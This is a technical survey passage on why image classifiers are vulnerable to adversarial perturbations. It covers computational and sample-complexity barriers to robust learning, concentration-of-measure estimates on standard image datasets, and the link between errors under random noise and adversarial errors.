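An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and makes no errors, but an attacker can set that bit to 0. A robust classifier ignores it, decodes the rest, computes g(x) and checks whether the last bit of the message matches. Computing g(x) takes exponential time. Any fast classifier that beat guessing under this attack could also predict g quickly, so none exists. Nakkiran's second task, described earlier, works the same way. The code lets the robust classifier withstand much larger changes to the bits.

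This result needs no unproved assumption, because functions so outnumber small programs that a randomly chosen g is hard enough. But producing the examples also requires computing g. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this by using a one-way permutation f, a reversible scrambling of strings that is easy to compute and hard to undo. The message becomes f(x) together with a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to predict from f(x). Whoever creates the examples picks x first, so they can compute both parts easily. This version assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved.

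In the example that introduced this world, no fast algorithm can do even ordinary classification. One class is random strings of n bits. The other is the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a random seed of n/2 bits into n bits that no fast test can tell from random ones. Only 2^(n/2) of the 2^n possible strings are outputs, so a random string almost certainly differs from every output in many bits. With unlimited time, a classifier could try every seed and check whether any output is close to the given string. For large n, this works even after an attacker flips about 5 percent of the bits.

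### Learning that takes too many examples

Schmidt and colleagues describe a task for which robust learning requires far more data than ordinary learning, whatever algorithm is used. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The centre θ is unknown and has length about √n, and σ is at most a constant times n^(1/4). The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

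A simple learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its N examples to obtain a vector w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. When σ = n^(1/4)/2 and n is large, one example is enough for a natural error below 1 percent, because the score w·x averages n in the direction of the correct label and has a standard deviation of only about n/4.

An attacker can shift this score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. With one example, those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so their absolute values add up to order σn, far larger than the score. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. The table shows this for n = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a centre with standard normal entries.

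| Examples N | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 100,000 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 43% |
| 10 | below 10⁻²⁵ | 0.3% |
| θ known exactly | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | about 10⁻³³ |

With five examples, the natural error is far too small to measure, yet an adversary can reach an error from nearly half of all inputs. This resembles the result on the spheres, but the cause here is a poor estimate of θ, and five more examples remove most of the adversarial error.

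Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of ε²√n examples are enough for robust learning when ε is at most a quarter but too large for one example to suffice. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√n/log n examples, every learner has an expected adversarial error of at least close to one half. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

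The lower bound depends on how well a learner can estimate θ. Given the examples, the best estimate is a shrunken average z̄, whose entries have a typical size of √(N/(σ² + N)). The attacker subtracts z̄ from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. From the learner's point of view, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack stays within its limit if the largest entry of z̄ is at most ε. The largest of n normal numbers is about √(2·ln n) times the typical size, which is why the bound contains a logarithm.

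*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in this model one labelled example suffices if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs reveal the line through the two centres, and the single label then shows which end is positive.

The gap also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues study a model like Nakkiran's first task, in which each coordinate is +1 or −1 and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand perturbations slightly smaller than a single coordinate's average signal. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 again undoes the attack for any ε below 1 and brings the number of examples needed back to one.

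### Why a modest number of examples is usually enough

Bubeck and colleagues show that there is a limit to how much a shortage of data can explain. Their theorem assumes a family of possible tasks and a finite list F of classifiers that contains a robust one for every task. The learner is not told which task it faces, and chooses the classifier from F with the lowest adversarial error on its training examples.

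Suppose the right classifier has no adversarial error at all. A classifier whose adversarial error exceeds η passes N independent examples with probability at most (1 − η)^N, which is less than e^(−ηN). The chance that any bad classifier on the list passes is therefore at most |F| · e^(−ηN). With

N = (ln|F| + ln 3)/η

examples from each class, the learner succeeds with probability at least two thirds. For a list of 2⁵⁰⁰ classifiers and η = 1 percent, this is about 35,000 examples. If even the best classifier has an adversarial error of δ, finding one with an error of at most δ + η takes on the order of ln|F| · (δ + η)/η² examples.

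Many families are infinite, so Bubeck and colleagues use a finite cover instead of a list of every task. A finite set of tasks covers the family if one can turn some task in the set into any given task in the family by moving a small share of the probability anywhere and moving all of it a short distance, at most ε′. The first change adds only a little to the error, and the second reduces the robust radius by at most ε′. The logarithm of the number of tasks in the cover then replaces ln|F|.

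If a neural network with p weights and ℓ layers can generate each class, this logarithm is at most of order pℓ, up to a further logarithmic factor. Learning a robust classifier, if one exists, therefore takes at most a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the generator. The two Gaussians have about 2ⁿ possible centres, each defining a different task, so the theorem gives an upper limit of order n examples, although only about √n are needed.

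For the spheres, the size of the cover does not grow with the dimension. Suppose the inner radius is 1 and the outer radius is an unknown number between 1.3 and 2.3. Ten evenly spaced outer radii cover the family to within 0.05, and the formula gives about 340 examples from each sphere for any n. With the norm rule, a single example from each sphere is enough.

The theorem ignores computing time. Comparing 2⁵⁰⁰ classifiers one at a time is impossible, and for some tasks there may be no shortcut.

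### Learning that takes too long

Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning can be intractable in the statistical query model. In this model, a learner chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of at most τ. It has no access to individual examples. Many standard methods fit this model, including gradient descent, which uses examples to estimate average gradients.

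The construction needs two distributions that have the same first few moments but whose values lie apart. For example, let A take the values −1 and 1 with probability one half each, and let B take the value 0 with probability two thirds and the values −√3 and √3 with probability one sixth each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal variable, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 from every value of B.

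The fourth moment is 1 for A and 3 for B. Distributions on more points can match more moments of the normal distribution. The points are zeros of successive Hermite polynomials, and if the first q moments match, the distance between the two sets of points is still of order 1/√q. Bubeck and colleagues then blur both distributions slightly so that they have smooth densities.

The construction hides the difference in k random perpendicular directions in n-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, one class follows A and the other follows B. In all remaining directions, both classes are normally distributed. Someone who knew the k directions could check along each one whether the input lies near a point of A or B, and take a vote. The vote withstands perturbations of order √(k/q).

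A learner that does not know the directions learns little from each query, because for almost every choice of directions, the query has nearly the same average on both classes as on pure Gaussian noise. The number of nearly perpendicular choices is exponential in a power of n, and each query can rule out only a tiny share of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if τ is exponentially small.

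So far, ordinary learning is as hard as robust learning. Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so that a linear classifier can identify the class from it. An attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference, which leaves the learner with the original problem. By the theorem on examples, about n examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier, but a statistical query learner cannot find one in reasonable time.

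The theorem is unconditional, but it applies only to a restricted type of learner. It does not cover methods that look at individual examples, such as nearest neighbours, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. The perturbations the robust classifier withstands are also small compared with typical inputs, which have length √n. They can be as long as any chosen constant, or nearly √(log n).

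A single query of the same kind would be enough to solve the spheres task. The function ‖x‖²/1.69 averages 0.59 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one, so a query with an error below 0.2 is accurate enough to place a threshold between the two. The spheres already differ in their second moments, while the two classes in the hidden-direction task agree on every moment up to a high order.

### Hiding a robust rule behind a secret key

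Bubeck, Lee and colleagues rely on cryptography to cover every kind of fast learner. Inputs in one class begin with a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and inputs in the other begin with a 1 followed by random bits. Ordinary learning is trivial because the first bit reveals the label. Once an attacker erases that bit, a learner has to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones.

The generator must have a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs recognisable. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works with a number M that is the product of two large secret primes. In one form, the generator repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by M, and outputs whether each result is odd or even, followed by the final result in full. With M = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the results are 16, 25 and 9. Someone who knows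 the two primes can take square roots to work backwards from the final result and check every bit. The generator's security depends on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which holds that nobody can quickly recognise squares modulo M without knowing the primes.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues state that someone with the key can classify quickly even under perturbations about as large as the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues dispute this. The key lets its holder recognise an intact output, but an attacker may have flipped some of the output's bits. The holder could try every possible set of flips, but for 1,000 bits there are about 166 million ways to flip three and about 3 × 10²³ ways to flip ten. Whether a faster method exists appears to depend on open questions in number theory.

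Degwekar and colleagues repair the construction with the error-correcting code from their other task. They replace the hard function g with a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with a secret key and looks random without it. Anyone with the key can quickly decode the message and check its last bit, even after an attacker flips an eighth of the code's bits, but a learner without the key can do no better than guess.

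This task also clearly separates the need for data from the need for computing time. A wrong key contradicts about half of the examples, so about 130 examples are enough to single out the right 128-bit key, but finding it by trial could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

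In these tasks, ordinary learning is easy only because the label was added to the input. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task without an added label. One class contains the codewords of a linear code, a set of strings defined by equations that add up bits modulo 2. The other class contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can find the equations from examples by Gaussian elimination. After an attacker flips a few random bits, telling the classes apart becomes a version of learning parity with noise, which many cryptographers believe is intractable.

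A secret set of short equations still allows robust classification. For example, suppose the strings have 28,800 bits and there are 3,600 secret equations, each involving 19 bits. Every codeword satisfies all the equations. Members of the other class are codewords with every bit flipped, and they violate all the equations because 19 is odd. If each bit appears in at most 19 equations, an attacker who flips 60 bits can affect at most 1,140 equations. An attacked codeword therefore violates at most 1,140 equations, while an attacked member of the other class violates at least 2,460. The classifier as printed sets its threshold at the total number of equations, which the number of violations can never exceed, but a threshold of half that total works.

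### From hard learning tasks to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. One-way functions exist if some task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90 percent of inputs under any allowed perturbation, but one fast attacker can perturb the inputs so that no efficient learner classifies more than 60 percent of them correctly.

In the proof, the two classes after the attack must be very different distributions, because the robust classifier tells them apart. But no efficient algorithm can do so. A standard result in cryptography turns any such pair into a one-way function, provided that examples of both can be generated quickly. The task with a randomly chosen function g does not meet this condition, so it does not prove that one-way functions exist.

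Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because each task either allows robust learning or provides new cryptography. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification produced cryptographic tools. So they suggest that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient learner can probably find one, even if nobody yet knows how.

This is an argument from plausibility, because most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist and deriving one from a natural task would not be a contradiction. The theorem also requires a single attacker that defeats every learner. Real attacks usually adapt to the classifier they target, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attacks would also imply one-way functions.

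### What each result assumes

| Result | Type of obstacle | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | No robust classifier | Smooth generator with many latent variables |
| *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* | No robust classifier | Class density that is not too high |
| Degwekar and colleagues, random hard function | Slow to run | No unproved assumption |
| Degwekar and colleagues, examples easy to generate | Slow to run | One-way permutations |
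| Schmidt and colleagues | Too many examples | No unproved assumption |
| Bubeck and colleagues, hidden directions | Slow to learn | No unproved assumption, but only for statistical query learners |
| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues | Slow to learn | Quadratic residuosity |
| Degwekar and colleagues, secret key | Slow to learn | One-way functions |
| Degwekar and colleagues, linear code | Slow to learn | Hardness of learning parity with noise |

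None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The cryptographic assumptions in the table rule out only polynomial-time attacks, which an algorithm that is merely faster than exponential does not provide. A proof that P equals NP would overturn those assumptions, but the theorems that need no unproved assumptions would still hold.

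### Where the spheres belong

None of these obstacles applies to the concentric spheres. The norm rule is robust, quick to compute and easy to learn. The task therefore belongs to the easiest part of the fifth world, because a suitable learning method is already known.

Degwekar and colleagues nevertheless cite the spheres, along with the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, as evidence for the first world, but add that this evidence concerns "certain specific models and training algorithms". This limits the claim to those models and algorithms, whereas their first world requires that no robust classifier of any kind exists for the task. The qualified claim is accurate for a quadratic network with fewer than n hidden units, which cannot avoid errors. The eight-layer ReLU network could represent a perfect classifier, so only the reference to training algorithms can apply to it.

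## Whether image data behave like the spheres

On the spheres, a classifier's natural error limits how far away its mistakes can be, and trained networks came close to that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ran a first check of whether this holds for real data, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels (n = 784). They constructed an error set that contains 1 percent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had a smaller natural error, 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average.

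### A distant error set for handwritten digits

The construction starts with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in a data set and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Data on a sphere vary equally in every direction, whereas on MNIST the first 100 directions account for most of the variation. Gilmer and colleagues took the top direction w, scaled to length 1, and defined the error set as every point x with w·x > b. They chose b so that the set contained 1 percent of the training images, then used the test images to measure the set's probability and the average distance to it.

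An image outside the error set is b − w·x away from the cut, so the error set is farther away on average when the images vary widely along w. A cut across a direction with little variation gave an error set with a probability of only one in 10,000 at an average distance of 0.084. If the images were normally distributed along both directions, the distances would correspond to standard deviations of about 2.8 for the direction with wide variation and 0.02 for the one with little.

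One can define a classifier that gives the wrong label beyond the cut and the right label everywhere else, although no trained classifier has this error set. A 1 percent error rate on MNIST therefore cannot by itself imply that the average distance is below 6.59. The convolutional network made fewer errors than this classifier, but its errors were five times closer to the data. The geometry of the data did not force them to be so close, so most of the network's fragility must come from the network or its training.

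Adversarial training supports this reading. Gilmer and colleagues cite a network by Mądry and colleagues with a natural error of 1.4 percent and an estimated average distance of 5.0. The estimate is probably too high, because the search that produced it may miss closer errors. Still, the distance rose almost fourfold while the natural error doubled, which is impossible for networks already close to the cap bound.

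### How little an error set has to spread

The same question can be asked for any data set and perturbation radius. Among all error sets with probability at least α, let h be the smallest probability that a set can have after it is expanded by ε:

h(α, ε) = inf{μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α}

Every classifier with a natural error of at least α has an adversarial error of at least h(α, ε). On the sphere, spherical caps determine this bound because they are the error sets that minimize adversarial error for a given natural error, but nobody knows the density of photographs or the shape of the error sets that would minimize it for them.

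Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples by searching a restricted family of sets. They used unions of T balls for Euclidean perturbations, and everything outside T boxes for attacks that may change every pixel by up to ε. They proved that the best set in such a family approaches the true optimum as T grows, if the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴. The family has to stay simple, since the results on training images did not carry over to new ones when they tried sets defined by a neural network.

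To find boxes, they rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, group the most crowded ones into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The error set then consists of unusual images and stays away from the dense groups, where expanding it would quickly add many images.

Any set found this way proves that h is no larger than the set's expanded probability, so a better search can only lower the estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) lowered it a great deal in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by using flat cuts, which divide the images by the value of w·x. If the attacker may change every pixel by ε, w·x can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. A good cut therefore needs images that are widely spread along w and weights concentrated on few pixels, just as a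 cap on a coordinate axis was harder to reach than one on the diagonal. Prescott and colleagues' search takes each principal direction, raises its entries to various powers, and keeps the best cut.

They tested the method on normally distributed data, where the exact answer is known. For α = 0.5 and ε = 1, the smallest possible expanded set has a probability of 84.13 percent, and the search found one with 84.18 percent. The box method found no expanded set smaller than the whole space. The table compares the two methods on images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers.

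| Data set | Largest pixel change | Target natural error | Expanded set, boxes | Expanded set, flat cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration of measure therefore does not rule out a classifier that errs on 5 percent of images and is robust on 93.7 percent. The adversarially trained network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison, published in 2018, had a robust accuracy of 47 percent. Its higher natural error, 12.7 percent, explains little of the difference. The box method found a slightly larger error set, covering 14.2 percent of images, that grew to only 29.2 percent when expanded, while the network's adversarial error was 53.0 percent. Newer networks may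 have narrowed the gap.

On MNIST, the trained network's adversarial error of 10.7 percent is well above the limit, because flat cuts give a comparable error set that expands to less than 2 percent. Mahloujifar and colleagues had earlier concluded that the network was close to the limit, because the box method gave an estimate of 8.3 percent for a similar natural error.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why image classifiers are vulnerable. Their measurements support this for the images and perturbations they tested. But their result is about whether a robust classifier exists. Building one from one of these sets requires knowing the true label of every image, and a learning algorithm may be unable to find anything like it.

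### Classes that fill almost no volume

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They place the data inside the unit ball, far enough from its surface that a perturbation of length ε cannot leave the ball. Suppose some classifier has an adversarial error of at most δ at radius ε under the corrupted-instance definition. Then for at least one class k there is a set S with

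Pr[x ∈ S | class k] ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C · e^(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels k. If all K classes are equally common, every class meets this condition with Kδ in place of δ and with C equal to the volume of the largest region.

For the proof, let A be the region labelled k and let S be the points of A whose whole ε-neighbourhood lies in A. A member of class k outside S is within reach of an error, so S must contain all but a share δ of the class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality states that the n-th root of volume grows at least additively when one adds two sets together point by point. Adding a ball of radius ε to S gives a set that still fits inside A, and A fits inside the unit ball. Together these facts give

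Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ e^(−nε) · Vol(A)

At n = 500 and ε = 0.1, nearly the whole class has to fit into less than 10⁻²¹ of the region the classifier assigns to it.

Every data set that the theorem covers meets the condition when measured against the whole unit ball. The data keep a distance ε from the ball's surface, so they lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is exponentially smaller. The theorem is therefore informative only as a comparison between a class and the region around it.

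A small volume is not sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The separate sufficient condition requires a set Sₖ for each class such that

Pr[x ∈ Sₖ | class k] ≥ 1 − δ and Pr[x is within 2ε of another class's set | class k] ≤ γ

Then there is a classifier whose adversarial error at radius ε is at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to points within ε of Sₖ, after removing overlaps. The condition relies on the separation between classes and sets no numerical limit on volume. For the concentric spheres, the two sets can be the spheres themselves, so δ and γ are both zero for every ε below 0.15, exactly the range in which the norm rule is robust.

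Pal and his co-authors also give an example with both classes on a single sphere. One class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a pole, and its density rises so steeply towards the pole that all angles up to 0.1 are equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the classifier cuts the sphere at the edge of the cap, a perturbation of angle 0.01 can move only 10 percent of the first class to the edge, in any dimension. If the first class were uniform over the cap, almost all of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge at n = 500. So the distribution within a class can determine whether the class is fragile, even when the sphere and the boundary stay the same.

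### Higher resolution and easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined how the volume of real image classes changes with dimension. They call a class that meets the volume condition "localized", to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Their June 2026 study uses three collections:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
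- ResynthDB, with 17,411 pictures by ten image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

They shrank each image to several resolutions, so that n varied while the content stayed the same. To estimate the volume of a class, they drew the smallest box around its images with sides along the principal directions, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). Even a constant positive λ makes the volume fall exponentially with n, and in the data λ grew. Between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, its average over the classes rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

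This is the opposite of what the impossibility theorems assume. With λ = 0.8, the theorem by Shafahi et al. for data in a cube would give no information unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeded about 0.25. The attacks in the study typically needed 10⁻⁴ or less.

The exact values of λ may be biased. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs more images than any class contains, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. When the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions, the sample's spread is also too small in many directions. For independent, normally distributed images, this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between the lowest and highest resolution, a small part of the observed rise. Varied copies of the same few photographs could produce a larger bias.

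The box around the whole VegSeed collection shrank too, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31. Much of the localization therefore reflects a property that all the images share, presumably that neighbouring pixels are similar. The boxes around the classes still shrank faster than the box around the collection, and the difference in λ between them grew from 0.37 to 0.60.

Attacks became easier, even though smaller classes might suggest safer classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for every combination of the three collections, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, four architectures and four training or defence methods. The architectures were MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP. The methods were ordinary training, adversarial training, and cleaning the input by JPEG compression or by a denoising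 network. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to make it misclassify 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolution, with the changes converted to Euclidean lengths.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
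|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per pixel fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 22, but the total length of the change rose because an image at the highest resolution has 39 times as many values. "Easier" therefore means that the change is less visible, even though its Euclidean length is greater. The earlier result on enlarged digits implies that repeating pixels alone would raise the length by a factor of 6.25, but the measured lengths grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.6.

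Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label followed the same trend. On VegSeed, they required 3.8 times the mean squared change of an unrestricted attack at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open, but the averaging argument used for the enlarged digits counts against the data being the cause. A classifier for large images can average blocks of pixels and then apply a classifier for small images, without losing robustness per pixel. This combined classifier might be less accurate on unperturbed images because averaging discards detail, and the study made its small images by interpolation instead of averaging. But higher resolution does not by itself remove a robust solution that was available at low resolution.

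Theoretical work also supports blaming the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that in very wide networks with random weights, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, relative to the input's length, shrinks like 1/√n. The result does not depend on the data distribution. For images of constant brightness, this scaling would reduce the mean squared change 39-fold between the two resolutions. In the trained networks it also fell, but by less.

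### Errors in random noise

The strongest evidence that image data behave like the spheres comes from images with added noise. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values produces copies that lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the original. The geometry of high-dimensional spheres therefore applies to these copies, however the original images are distributed.

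Nicolas Ford, Gilmer and two co-workers used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a flat boundary separates an image x from the errors, and a share μ of the noisy copies falls beyond it. The nearest error is then at distance

d(x, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent in noise, this distance is 0.23. For CIFAR-10 images (n = 3072), a typical noise vector has length 5.5, about 24 times this distance. A network that occasionally fails under strong noise should therefore also fail under a much smaller, well-chosen perturbation.

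The formula assumes a flat boundary, which a network need not have, so Ford and his co-workers tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred on 1 percent of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the search found one at 0.189.

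They also compared the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error with the Gaussian isoperimetric bound described earlier. All five networks in this test came close to the bound, as the 60 models had on the spheres. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing errors in noise. Several published defences that later attacks had broken did not reduce errors in noise at all, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness. The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations better without making fewer errors in noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

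These findings are compatible with those of Prescott and colleagues. Most clean images need not be near an error just because a few are misclassified, but when a network misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, most of those copies must be near an error. The explanation must then account for the errors on noisy images, which Ford and his co-workers found hard to eliminate. After training on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15, a network classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images.

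Later work shows that noise tests can easily miss nearby errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, a gradient attack succeeded on 90 percent of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, only 2.6 percent of the images were misclassified at least once, compared with 41 percent at up to ten times the length.

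If the boundary were flat and lay at the distance the attack found, the figure at ten times the length would be even lower, about 3 in 100,000 images. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. Overestimating it by a factor of about 1.6 would be enough to produce the 41 percent.

Studies disagree on how much training with noise helps. Ford et al. found a moderate gain in robustness, while Sutton et al. found little gain and a large loss of accuracy. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a much larger benefit on a controlled visual task where training approximated unlimited data. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since the network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images fitted its training set almost perfectly but failed on new images.

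Kindermans and Staats also restricted the attack to the surface the data lie on, as Gilmer and colleagues had done on the spheres. This removed 90 percent of the adversarial errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between classes. Training with noise had a similar effect. On the spheres, the restricted attack still found errors near typical points, even though every point on a sphere is equally far from the other class.
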